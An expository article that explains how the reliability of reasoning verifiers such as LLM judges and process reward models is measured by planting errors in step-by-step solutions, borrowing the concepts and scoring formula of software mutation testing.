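# Measuring verifier quality by deliberately injecting errors into reasoning chains

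## Mutation testing and the checking of step-by-step reasoning

Large language models usually write out their reasoning step by step before answering a hard problem. A verifier reads those steps and judges whether they are correct. It can be a second language model, a smaller model trained to score steps, a rule-based program or a person. Verifiers sometimes accept bad steps and reject good ones, and anyone who relies on one needs some idea of how often. One way to find out is to plant an error at a known place in correct reasoning and see whether the verifier flags it. Software engineers have evaluated their tests in much the same way since the 1970s, using a method they call mutation testing. People who measure verifiers have borrowed its vocabulary and main formula, and they face several of the same problems.

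### Planting faults in a program

A test suite is a set of inputs to a program and the outputs the program should give for them. The suite passes if every output is correct. But a suite that checks almost nothing also passes, so a pass is only reassuring if the suite would have failed on a faulty program. In mutation testing, the tester checks this by making faulty copies of the program, running the suite on each, and counting how many copies fail.

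Take a one-line program that works out what a shop earns from a delivery of pens:

`takings = (boxes * pens_per_box - faulty) * price`

A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of small edit. The rule "replace a minus sign with a plus sign" turns this program into a mutant:

`takings = (boxes * pens_per_box + faulty) * price`

Suppose the suite's only test is a delivery of 10 boxes of 5 pens, none faulty, at 1 dollar per pen, with an expected result of 50 dollars. Both versions return 50, so the mutant survives. If a second test includes 3 faulty pens, the original returns 47 and the mutant returns 53. The suite now fails on the mutant, and testers say that it has killed it. The mutant survived at first because no test included faulty pens. According to the University of Washington's *mutation basics*, a surviving mutant shows that a small change to the program can introduce a defect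 that the suite does not detect.

Offutt and Untch's *Mutation 2000* gives three conditions for a test to kill a mutant. The test must reach the altered statement, the altered statement must put the program into a wrong internal state, and that wrong state must carry through to the output. The first pen test meets only the first condition, because adding zero and subtracting zero give the same result.

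The tester first runs every test on the original program. If an output is wrong, the tester fixes the bug before using that test again. The tester then runs the tests on the mutants. Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, survive any test the tester adds because they behave exactly like the original program. For example, replacing `boxes * pens_per_box` with `pens_per_box * boxes` doesn't change the result. Jia and Harman point out in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* that no algorithm can find all equivalent mutants, because the equivalence of two programs is in general undecidable. A person usually has to identify them by hand.

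The mutation score leaves them out of the count. With K for the mutants killed, M for all mutants and E for the equivalent ones, the formula, which Wong (2013), in *Mutation Testing*, gives in slightly different letters, is

**score = K / (M − E)**

If a tool makes 50 mutants, 5 of them equivalent, and the suite kills 36, the score is 36/45, or 0.80. Including the equivalent mutants in the total would lower the score to 0.72 and limit even a perfect suite to 0.90.

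Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in a 1971 class term paper, but most people cite *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) as the start of the field. For a long time the method required too much computation for everyday use. Mothra, a 1987 toolset for Fortran programs, had 22 mutation operators and produced very large numbers of mutants, each of which had to be run against the tests. Researchers later found that five of the operators were nearly as effective as all 22, and using only those five reduced the computation at least fourfold on small programs and up to fiftyfold on larger ones. Offutt and Untch wrote in 2000 that industry had still failed to adopt the technique, but it has since done so. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes a system that shows working developers at most one mutant per line of code, and reports that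 they write stronger tests in response to the mutants or in anticipation of them. Language models now write mutants too. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model receives a programming problem, its correct solution and, in one condition, the existing tests, and produces a single mutant. If the mutant passes those tests, it is run against a larger suite to determine whether it has exposed a serious gap.

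### Two assumptions

Mutants cover only a small fraction of possible faults, those one small edit away from the original program. DeMillo and colleagues gave two reasons why that might be enough. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is correct or nearly so, which means a few small changes would repair most real faults. The coupling effect is that test data exposing all simple faults is, in the 1978 wording that Jia and Harman quote, "so sensitive that it also implicitly distinguishes more complex errors".

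Two years later, three of the same people helped to state this more exactly in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980). In the paper, P is the program, P\* is the function it computes, f is the function it should compute, and Φ is the set of programs close to P. The competent programmer hypothesis is that either P\* = f or some program Q in Φ has Q\* = f. Suppose a tester has a set of test inputs D such that P gives the right output on every input in D, and every program in Φ either computes the same function as P or gives a different output from P on at least one input in D.

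P is therefore correct. If it were not, then by the hypothesis some neighbour Q would be. Q would compute a different function from P, so the two would disagree on some input in D. But they cannot, because P is right on every input in D and Q is right everywhere.

The argument is sound but impractical, because Φ is far too large to search in full. Testers therefore use a small subset of Φ, the mutants proper, and rely on the coupling effect, the assumption that inputs which separate P from the mutants will also separate it from the rest of Φ. The competent programmer hypothesis lets testers ignore distant faults, and the coupling effect lets them skip most of the near ones. Both are empirical claims about people and programs, and *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) finds the evidence good for the coupling effect but inconclusive for the competent programmer hypothesis.

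### Reasoning chains and the verifiers that read them

A reasoning chain is a written sequence of steps that leads from a problem to an answer. For example, the problem might be to find how much money a shop takes in if it receives 12 boxes of 8 pens, 15 of the pens are faulty, and it sells the rest at 2 dollars each.

- Step 1: 12 × 8 = 96, so the shop receives 96 pens.
- Step 2: 96 − 15 = 81, so it has 81 pens to sell.
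- Step 3: 81 × 2 = 162, so it takes 162 dollars.

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) sorts the verifiers that can check a chain like this by how they work. Rule-based verifiers apply fixed checks, for instance to the format of an answer or its match with a reference. They take little compute but are brittle. A crude rule will treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers. Discriminative verifiers are models that output a score. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer, here the 162 dollars, while a process reward model, or PRM, scores each of the three steps. Generative verifiers write a critique and then a verdict. The simplest is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to check the work. Symbolic verifiers translate the steps into a program or logical formulas that a machine can check.

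*Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the practice of scoring each reasoning step to work at DeepMind in 2022. OpenAI followed in 2023 with PRM800K, a large set of human labels for individual steps, and found that process reward models judged reasoning better than outcome models did.

A PRM's score can mean two different things, and the difference matters when testing PRMs with planted errors. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the score as the probability that the step is correct, but notes that other researchers use it for the probability that the chain, continued from this point, will end in the right answer. If a model would probably notice an error and recover, the second kind of PRM should give the faulty step a fairly high score. A tester who plants that error and records the high score as a miss is penalizing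 the PRM for not judging whether the step is correct, which it wasn't trained to do.

Verifiers matter because other processes depend on their verdicts, most directly filtering. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same question and the system keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does this with N between 8 and 128 on a set of competition mathematics problems. A larger N gives more chances of a good answer, but also more chances of a wrong answer that the verifier scores too highly.

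A second use is to grade the reasoning itself, which checking the final answer cannot do. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians read solutions by twelve language models and mark the earliest wrong step. Among solutions with a *correct* final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those in the hardest, Olympiad-level set contained an error. The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts audit the explanations that four models gave when asked to find a memory fault in program code. Depending on the model, 19 to 34% of the responses relied on claims about code or conventions the model had not seen.

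A verifier's mistakes can also affect training. In *FaithMed* (2026), a judge scores each step of a model's medical reasoning against a list of criteria, and the combined score becomes part of the reward from which the model learns. The model therefore earns reward for errors that the judge misses and loses reward for correct steps that the judge scores too low.

Researchers plant errors, even though models make many on their own, mostly because natural errors are slow to find and label. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics checked each solution in ProcessBench, with up to two more added if they disagreed. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. On the wrong solutions to the hardest problems, the first three annotators agreed less than half the time. A planted error is already labelled, because the person or program that planted it can record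 where and what it is.

### What takes the place of what

Apply the earlier operator, minus to plus, to step 2 of the pen chain, and carry the result forward:

- Step 1: 12 × 8 = 96, so the shop receives 96 pens.
- Step 2: 96 + 15 = 111, so it has 111 pens to sell.
- Step 3: 111 × 2 = 222, so it takes 222 dollars.

The original chain is called the base chain, this altered copy is the mutant, and the plus sign in step 2 is the seeded error. Step 3 has a new number but no new mistake, since 222 follows correctly from 111. A good verifier flags the mutant but not the base chain. A better one also identifies step 2 as the source of the error, which is called localisation. The other parts of the analogy correspond as follows.

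| Mutation testing | Testing a verifier |
|---|---|
| Correct program | Base chain |
| Mutation operator | Mutation operator |
| Faulty copy of the program | Mutant: a copy of the chain with a seeded error |
| Test suite | Verifier |
| The suite fails on the mutant | The verifier flags the mutant |
| Equivalent mutant: behaves like the original | Equivalent mutant: the edited chain is still correct |
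| Mutation score | Kill rate |

The formula carries over as long as K excludes flags on edited chains that are still correct. Software testers don't need this precaution because no test can kill an equivalent mutant, but a verifier can flag a correct chain. Suppose 20 of 200 edited chains are still correct, and the verifier flags 145 of the 200, including 10 of the correct ones. Those 10 flags are false alarms, so K is 135 and the kill rate is 135/180, or 0.75.

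The two assumptions carry over less well to reasoning chains. Here the competent programmer hypothesis would be that a model which gets a problem wrong usually writes something close to a correct chain. That seems reasonable for slips, like a wrong product or a lost minus sign, but much less so when the model has misread the question or chosen a method that cannot work, because no small edit will repair the chain. ProcessBench counts misunderstood concepts and unwarranted assumptions as errors alongside miscalculations, so both kinds were evidently expected. "Close" is also harder to define for chains than for code. The pen mutant contains one mistake, yet two of its three lines differ from the base chain, and in a chain of twenty steps an early slip could change nearly every line.

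If the coupling effect held for verifiers, one that catches simple seeded errors would catch complicated ones too. There is some reason to expect this for programs, because a test checks only outputs and can detect a wrong output whatever fault caused it. Errors in prose do not all show up in one place that a verifier can check. A verifier that recomputes every sum will catch every false sum but pass the pen mutant, because 96 + 15 is 111. The step is wrong because the shop cannot sell faulty pens, and the verifier can detect that only by going back to the problem. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had more difficulty spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or a fabrication. A high kill rate on one kind of edit is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another until someone has measured both.

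### Where the analogy is loose

A software test runs the program and mechanically compares its output with the expected output. A verifier reads prose and judges whether it is correct, so it may reject correct prose as well as miss errors. Mutation testing guards against the equivalent problem by requiring the suite to pass on the original program before any mutant counts, so a suite that failed everything would never receive a score.

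A verifier that flags nearly everything can still get a high kill rate. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted 300 faults in records of a simulated customer-service agent and gave them, mixed with 100 clean records, to five judges. One judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faults, the highest kill rate of the five, but it also flagged all 100 clean records. A 14-billion-parameter model with the same instructions caught about 86% of the faults and raised no false alarms, and it is hard to imagine anyone preferring the first judge. A verifier's kill rate, unlike a test suite's, needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate.

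The two fields also differ over what makes an edit harmless. In software only behaviour counts, so a change that never affects the output is equivalent by definition. In a reasoning chain the steps themselves are being checked. If step 2 of the pen chain read "96 + 15 = 81", the answer would still be 162 dollars, but the chain would contain a false statement. The tester has to consider what the steps mean to decide whether the edited chain is still correct, and cannot find out by running it.

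Making the edits is harder too. Program code has a grammar, so a tool can find every minus sign and swap it, but prose can express subtraction without a minus sign, as in "that leaves 81 good pens". Hu and colleagues say that mutation testing "does not transfer directly to natural language reasoning", so they have the model write its reasoning into a record with named fields, which a program can alter precisely.

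Finally, a surviving mutant is less useful for improving a verifier than for improving a test suite. A software tester who finds one can write a new test without affecting the old ones. Developers usually cannot add a single check to a language model. They can change the prompt or train the model further, but either may change its verdicts on unrelated chains. A verifier's kill rate is also an estimate from a sample, because the verifier will be used on chains that nobody has written yet, whereas a test suite is for one program, which can be mutated as often as the tester likes.

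### Two neighbouring practices

Researchers also plant errors in reasoning chains to study the model that does the reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to school mathematics problems, some containing a false equation, and had the models finish them. Small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy. This test measures how much an error reduces a model's accuracy, but not whether the model would have flagged the error if asked to check. A model might well do badly on one measure and well on the other.

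The other practice mutates the verifier's own code. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) took a conventional program that checks files of evidence and disabled, one at a time, the 112 statements that let it reject a file. The program's tests and a set of deliberately corrupted sample files detected only 37 of these changes, a score of 0.33. This is mutation testing in its original sense, with the verifier as the program being mutated. The score measures how well the tests check the verifier, and it can only be computed for verifiers that reject files through lines of code that can be removed.

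## Making sure that a planted error is an error

A kill rate is meaningful only if every mutant counted contains an error, the error is where the tester says it is, and nothing else in the chain is wrong. A mistake at any stage of making a mutant can make its label wrong: choosing a base chain, editing a step, deciding whether to change the later steps, confirming that the result is wrong, and recording the error's location and type.

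### Choosing the base chain

Suppose the pen chain had started with an unnoticed slip, 12 × 8 = 86, and the tester then planted an error in step 3. A good verifier would flag step 1. If the tester only asks whether the verifier found an error, this counts as a kill, even though the verifier may not have checked step 3. If the tester asks which step is wrong, the same answer counts as a miss. When the verifier also flags the base chain, which contains the same slip, the tester records a false alarm. With slips like this in 10 of 100 base chains, a perfect verifier would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 10%.

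A chain can reach the correct final answer and still contain an error, as some solutions in ProcessBench do. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, chose their 720 base chains by final answer, so some may contain errors that nobody planted. This affects their comparisons between kinds of edit less, because an error already in a base chain is usually present in every edited copy of it.

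Human step labels are a better guide. PRM800K, the dataset described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), has over a million labels on about 102,000 solutions. Labellers had to answer 30 quality-control questions before the main phase, and the team dropped unusable labels before training, which left about 800,000. For *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took from PRM800K only the chains in which every step had a positive label. But labels depend on what the labellers were told to look for. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators marked the first "major mistake", defined as a step that states something incorrect or that would have to be undone to reach the solution. A true statement with no justification meets neither condition, so a fully approved chain can still have gaps.

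In formal proofs, a program can check for errors without human judgement. Lean, a proof assistant, does this for proofs written in its own formal language. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, began with 56,090 proofs and kept the 39,492 that Lean accepted. They mutated these and kept only the mutants that Lean rejected, since some edits had produced another correct proof. This gave them 260,125 faulty proofs. A rejected proof does not necessarily contain a false statement, however, because one of their operators swaps a proof command for a similar one, and a weaker command can fail to establish a true statement.

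Most reasoning chains are in prose, which is harder to check. *LeanPRM* (2026) has a model write each prose step together with its Lean counterpart. Lean checks the formal version, and a second model checks that the prose states the same mathematics. The weak point is the match between the prose and the formal version. *LeanSide* (2026), which also uses Lean to check prose proofs, reports that its system marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error.

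The third option is to generate a chain that is correct by construction. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start from a conclusion and work backwards through templates for logical rules, while a symbolic prover checks that each step follows from the ones before. They turn the chain into prose only at the end, so an unplanned error could get in mainly during that translation. For the pen problem, a short script that picks the numbers and fills in three sentences would do the same job. The drawback is that such chains contain only the kinds of reasoning that somebody wrote a template for. A script is probably the best choice for school arithmetic, but for Olympiad proofs in ordinary prose there is little alternative to human labels.

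### Five edits to the pen chain

In the base chain, step 2 is 96 − 15 = 81 and step 3 is 81 × 2 = 162. The table shows five ways to edit the chain.

| Edit | What the chain now contains | Is it an error? | What a verifier could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong subtraction, later steps unchanged | 96 − 15 = 71, then 81 × 2 = 162 | Yes, in step 2 | The subtraction, or the clash between 71 and 81 |
| Wrong subtraction, carried to the answer | 96 − 15 = 71, then 71 × 2 = 142 | Yes, in step 2 | The subtraction, or its own answer to the problem |
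| Rewording | "Setting aside the 15 faulty pens leaves 81", then 81 × 2 = 162 | No | Nothing, so any flag is a false alarm |
| Added assumption | "There is no sales tax, so 81 × 2 = 162" | Depends on the problem | The wording of the problem |
| Deleted step | 12 × 8 = 96, then 81 × 2 = 162 | Depends on the standard of proof | The unexplained jump from 96 to 81 |

Although the rewording is useless as a mutant, it can serve as a control. If a verifier flags the rewording as often as the wrong subtraction, it is reacting to signs of editing. *MemDoctor* (2026), which plants errors in the stored memory of AI agents, uses a control of this kind. It reverses only the order of the sentences in each record, then compares the damage from the reordering with the damage from the planted error.

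The problem doesn't mention sales tax. In a school exercise, that means there is none, so the added sentence is harmless. In a bookkeeping exam, a marker could fairly call it an unsupported premise. An extra assumption matters more in a proof, because the writer may have proved a weaker claim than the one set. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that human graders consistently penalised unstated assumptions of this sort, while a language model gave 0.9 out of 1 to a proof that was missing an assumption about connectivity. A tester who wants a definite error should plant an assumption that the problem contradicts, for example that customers buy only half of the good pens.

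### Carrying the error forward

The first two edits in the table contain the same false subtraction. In the first, an unpropagated edit, the number of pens changes from 71 to 81 from one line to the next. A verifier can notice that without doing any arithmetic or knowing what the problem was. In the second, a propagated edit, step 3 follows from step 2, so the verifier has to check whether 71 follows from what came before. Unpropagated edits therefore mostly test whether a verifier spots contradictions, and a high kill rate on them may be weak evidence that it checks inferences.

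Mittal and Arike leave the later steps unchanged, but in one of their tasks the judge sees only the steps up to and including the altered one, so no later step can contradict it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) also cuts chains at the first error, but does so because it is unclear how to label a later step that reasons correctly from a wrong number. Cutting takes little work, but the tester should cut the base chains at the same places. Otherwise a verifier could identify the mutants by their missing endings.

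Taşaltı and colleagues tested how consistency affects a judge's verdict. They were auditing a score that counts a solution only if its answer is right and an LLM judge approves the reasoning. They made several altered copies of each of their 720 solutions and recorded how often three judges accepted the copies.

| Judge | Unedited | One number changed mid-chain | Only the final answer changed | Answer changed wherever it appears |
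|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% | 18% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% | 34% | 54% |
| R1-distill | 90% | 92% | 71% | 62% |

The chains in the last column contain more wrong text than those in the column before it, yet the first two judges accepted them more often, apparently because each chain agreed with its answer. R1-distill accepted them less often. The mid-chain column is more surprising because those edits were also unpropagated, and few people would expect them to have no effect. A contradiction evidently helps these judges much more when it involves the final answer than when it is in an intermediate step.

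There are two reasons for caution. The team replaced a number wherever it appeared but did not recompute the chain, so the line that first produces the answer will usually be visibly false on its own. They also did not check by hand whether later steps used each mid-chain number. Some of those edits may have changed only side calculations where a lenient reader would call them typos, which makes them doubtful mutants.

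Chi and Wang use a prover to check each planted error and carry it through the rest of the chain. For a base chain with steps s₁ to s_T, P_k is everything that the initial facts and the steps before s_k establish. The method replaces s_k with a corrupted step and uses the prover to check whether the new conclusion can still be derived from P_k. If it can, the method rejects the edit. Otherwise, the prover recomputes every later step as if the false conclusion were true. In the pen chain, P₂ contains the facts of the problem and the 96 pens. "81 pens to sell" follows from P₂, but "71 pens to sell" does not. This check would miss a step that reaches a true conclusion by using a rule backwards, so for errors of that type the method checks the direction of the rule and the order of the steps instead.

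It is harder to propagate a planted error through a prose chain that has no symbolic version. A script can carry a changed number, such as 71, through later calculations, but a person or a language model has to rewrite the rest of a longer argument, and a model may silently correct the error.

### Edited chains that are still correct

The reworded pen chain is an equivalent mutant. No algorithm can find all equivalent mutants in software, and estimates of how common they are vary widely. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* cites 5 to 20% of generated mutants, and *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites 4 to 39%. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, treat the share as negligible and leave equivalent mutants in the denominator of the mutation score.

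That is riskier with verifiers. Let *e* be the share of edited chains that are still correct, *k* the true kill rate on the rest, and *f* the rate at which the verifier flags the correct ones. If the tester counts every flag as a kill, then

**raw score = (1 − e) × k + e × f**

A perfect verifier has *k* = 1 and *f* = 0. If 10% of the mutants are equivalent, its raw score is 0.90, which is also the highest score a test suite could get, but a verifier that flags everything scores 1.00. If 39% were equivalent, the perfect verifier would score 0.61.

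For prose, whether a mutant is equivalent also depends on the standard of proof. Under the grading policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a gap counts as an error only if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader cannot fill it by standard methods. The deleted pen step meets the first condition but not the second, because a competent reader can see that 81 is 96 less the 15 faulty pens, so the mutant is equivalent. Under a stricter prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the judge must treat an equality claimed without intermediate steps as a gap and ask whether a competition submission would need more justification. The same deletion might well be an error under that standard.

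A formal standard is stricter still. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that concludes "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. The formal verifier rejected the step, while the LLM judges accepted it. *LogicGraph* attributes this to the judges' bias towards filling gaps, which is right if the task is strict derivation. But a reader with the list of rules could restore the missing one, so the judges' verdict would be defensible under the more lenient policy. *PRMBench* (2025) counts redundancy among its planted errors, even though a redundant step could be removed without affecting the solution's correctness.

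The verifier's prompt needs to specify which standard applies. In *Critical or Compliant?*, detection of omitted steps rose from 31% with a generic prompt to 79% with a prompt based on a list of error types, at the same 20% false-alarm rate. Under the generic prompt, the verifier probably missed many omissions because it applied a different standard, not because it couldn't detect them. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. A tester can also score gaps separately instead of deciding whether they count as errors. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) has graders distinguish a "critical error", which breaks the chain of logic, from a "justification gap", where the conclusion may be right but the argument for it is incomplete.

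### Sorting the doubtful cases

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* shows what happens when someone examines the survivors. Its best-performing setup left 65 mutants that had passed both the original tests and a much larger suite. One of the researchers sorted them by hand:

- 9 were equivalent. One was a cosmetic change, 5 reached the same outputs by a different method, and 3 went wrong only on inputs that the task excluded.
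- 7 were ambiguous. In one, the task was to merge three dictionaries, but the specification didn't say which value to keep if two of them shared a key.
- 49 were real faults that both suites had missed. One task was to count how often a string appears inside another, and no test tried an empty string.

Treating every change that survives a strong test suite as equivalent would have hidden 49 misses. Only one person sorted the changes, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. Disagreement seems most likely in the ambiguous class, which should also include the sales-tax edit because the problem leaves the matter open.

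Software testers need to check only the surviving mutants for equivalence, because a killed mutant is certainly not equivalent. Someone testing a verifier also has to check the flagged mutants, preferably before seeing the verdicts.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of expert checking. It covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with some errors planted and others natural. GPT-4 drafted a correct and a flawed solution to each of a set of graduate-level science questions, and 20 experts, 17 of them with a relevant doctorate, accepted, revised or rewrote the drafts. The team told them to make the flaw subtle but to leave a clear first error that other experts would agree on. The experts changed 165 of the 198 flawed drafts. They also revised or rewrote 45 of the 191 correct solutions that the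 team kept, so nearly a quarter of those base chains needed work before use.

For another set, the team had GPT-4 corrupt published solutions to university-level problems, most of them mathematical, and reviewed the results by hand. They kept 95 of the 187 questions with detailed solutions. They excluded the rest because the original solution contained a mistake or was too brief to verify, or because GPT-4 had not introduced a reasonable error. Four of the 95 corrupted solutions they kept reached the right answer by coincidence, so a tester cannot confirm a mutant just by checking that its answer has changed.

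Planted errors are easier to confirm in programming problems, because the team could run each corrupted program and keep it only if it failed a test. Even so, when two programmers reviewed each problem, 32 of 650 cases needed a third opinion.

Expert opinion varied a lot on the medical arguments. Models wrote these arguments without being told to plant errors, and two clinicians reviewed each sentence of the ones about surgery. Both objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479. The team labelled those 479 ambiguous, and Recchia and colleagues left such sentences out when they tested models. If they had relied on a single clinician, many of the 479 would have gone into the data as definite errors.

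### Asking a language model to confirm

Experts are expensive, so testers often ask a language model whether the edited chain is really wrong. But this confirming model may miss the same errors as the verifier. Suppose a tester makes 100 valid mutants, of which the verifier catches 80 and misses 20. If the confirming model also finds no error in those 20, the tester discards them as equivalent, and the verifier's kill rate rises from 0.80 to 1.00 even though it still misses the same errors.

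There is some evidence that models share blind spots. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined a grader built on OpenAI's o3 model and found serious grading errors on 28.9% of o3's own solutions, against 23.3% and 16.9% of solutions from two other sources. The difference might partly reflect how hard each set was to grade. The grader also tended to treat fatal gaps as minor omissions, much as the judges in *LogicGraph* did, and models from different companies could easily share that tendency. Taşaltı and colleagues add that two judges that both go by the final answer will agree without either having checked the reasoning.

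Mittal and Arike used a language model to write their errors. As part of their argument that the errors are valid, they note that all three judges under test caught 79.8% of them. This is reasonable evidence that the caught errors are real, although judges also flag some correct steps. It doesn't help with the other fifth, where the tester most needs to know whether the judge failed or the edit was harmless.

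A model checks planted errors better if it has information that the verifier lacks. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the experts' in 78.5% of cases, compared with 69.1% for the best model that saw only the flawed solution. A tester can also show the model the exact edit, so that it only has to decide whether the new step follows from the earlier ones. If a calculator, a test or a prover can decide this, it is better to use that tool than a model. A person should check a random sample of the remaining mutants, including some that the model rejected.

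### Recording the place and kind

Chi and Wang store each example as a goal, the correct chain, the corrupted chain, the position *k* of the first error, and its type *e*. Keeping both chains lets anyone inspect the edit later. For chains written in prose, it also helps to record the standard of proof and whether the later steps were recomputed.

An error does not always show up where the tester planted it. When Wang and colleagues replaced one theorem in a Lean proof with a similar one, the failure sometimes appeared much later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the same problem in verifiers that read a chain block by block. The first block they reject may follow from an earlier mistake that looked plausible when they read it.

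How to label the steps after a planted error is a matter of convention. After the false subtraction in step 2, step 3 (71 × 2 = 142) is correct arithmetic but gives the wrong figure for the shop's takings. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* labels every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, whereas a tester interested in individual inferences would mark only step 2. A PRM that gives step 3 a high score is wrong under the first convention and right under the second, so the tester has to record which one they used.

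## Kinds of edit that suit natural-language reasoning

Mutation operators for program code swap one symbol for another. Some errors in prose can be made the same way, but symbol swaps won't produce an argument that leaves out a condition, assumes its own conclusion or gives a bad reason for a true claim. Testers who work with prose therefore need a wider set of operators, some of which can easily leave the chain correct.

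### Ten operators

Some of the examples in this table come from the pen chain, and the others are single lines from short mathematical arguments.

| Operator | Before | After | What the verifier must do | Risk of an equivalent mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number or sign | 96 − 15 = 81 | 96 − 15 = 71 | Recompute | Low, if the text determines the right value |
| Swapped quantity | 81 × 2 = 162, so it takes 162 dollars | 96 × 2 = 192, so it takes 192 dollars | Compare the step with the problem | Low, unless the two quantities are equal |
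| Flipped comparison or quantifier | Some even numbers are multiples of 4 | All even numbers are multiples of 4 | Recall a fact or find a counterexample | High if the edit only weakens the claim |
| Dropped condition | ab = ac and a ≠ 0, so b = c | ab = ac, so b = c | See that something is missing | High |
| Misapplied rule | (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² | (a + b)² = a² + b² | Recall the rule | Low, except in special cases such as b = 0 |
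| Unsupported assumption | 81 × 2 = 162, so it takes 162 dollars | After a 10% card fee, it takes 145.80 dollars | Compare the step with the problem | Low if the answer changes, high if it doesn't |
| Circular step | n² is even, so n is even, because odd numbers have odd squares | n² is even, so n is even, because n is a multiple of 2 | Compare the reason with the claim | Medium |
| Contradiction with an earlier step | n is odd, so n + 1 is even (an earlier step shows that n is odd) | n is even, so n + 1 is odd | Compare two passages | Low |
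| Deleted step | 96 − 15 = 81, then 81 × 2 = 162 | 81 × 2 = 162 | See that something is missing | High |
| True conclusion, false justification | 91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91 | 91 is not prime, because it ends in 1 | Check the reason separately from the conclusion | Low |

Two of the edited lines, "96 × 2 = 192" and "n is even, so n + 1 is odd", are correct on their own, so a verifier that checks each step in isolation will accept them.

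A tester should only change numbers that the rest of the text determines. Changing a number is the safest edit in the pen chain because a reader can recompute every value, but it is riskier in research papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a manual audit of 40 errors from a larger set planted in papers. The auditors judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous, and the doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and altered empirical claims. If a paper reports 212 participants and an edit makes it 221, for example, the rest of the text may not show which figure is right.

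Strengthening or reversing a comparison or quantified claim is a safer way to introduce an error than weakening it, though the tester still has to check that the new claim is false. Changing "x > 3" to "x ≥ 3" weakens a true claim but leaves it true, and changing "all" to "some" usually does the same. The argument then fails only if a later step needs the stronger version.

Dropping a condition does no harm if the problem or an earlier step already supplies it. For example, the step from ab = ac to b = c is fine in a chain that has already shown that a is not zero. A tester can make sure that the condition matters by choosing a problem whose answer changes without it. In one such example from *PRMBench*, the problem is to solve (√(x − 3))² = 5, and the faulty chain replaces the left side with |x − 3| and gets x = 8 and x = −2. Only 8 is a solution, because x = −2 would put a negative number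 under the square root. The edit is certainly an error, but a verifier can catch it by substituting −2 into the equation, so it may not test whether the verifier notices missing conditions.

A deleted step can be harmless too, like the missing pen subtraction under a lenient standard of proof. A circular step is a little more likely to be a real error, but it is only redundant if the chain properly supports the claim elsewhere. An apparent contradiction can also be harmless in a proof by cases, where "n is even" may open the next case.

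Any such list reflects someone's view of what goes wrong, and there are other ways to compile one. *Mubric* (2026) derives its 201 edit operators from defects in real model responses. Of these, 34 leave something out. When *Mubric* sorts the operators by both the change they make and the quality they damage, the largest group is 17 that break the logic of a response. Operators taken from real defects are more likely to resemble natural errors, at least for the models that supplied the responses.

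### Rules, models and experts

A tester can apply an operator with a fixed rule, ask a language model to write the error, or ask an expert to.

A fixed rule, such as a script that finds a number and changes it, gives the most control. The script records exactly where the edit is, makes the same kind of edit in every chain and leaves the other words alone, so a verifier can't detect the edit from a change in style. This works well for numbers, signs and set phrases such as "at least". A script can also delete a sentence, but it can't check whether the argument needed it. Most scripts can't write circular steps or false reasons, because that requires understanding the argument. Reasoning in structured records is easier to edit by rule, and Hu and colleagues have 13 operators for it. Rules also tend to produce errors that few people or models would make, like "12 × 8 = 41".

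A language model can attempt any of the ten operators. *PRMBench* gave GPT-4o a problem, its answer, a correct chain and a description of one type of error. It asked the model to write a chain that "appears plausible but is incorrect", list the steps it had changed and the steps that were now wrong, and explain the change. The resulting errors are fluent and often carry through to the answer, but the tester no longer knows exactly what has changed, and the model's own list of wrong steps may be mistaken.

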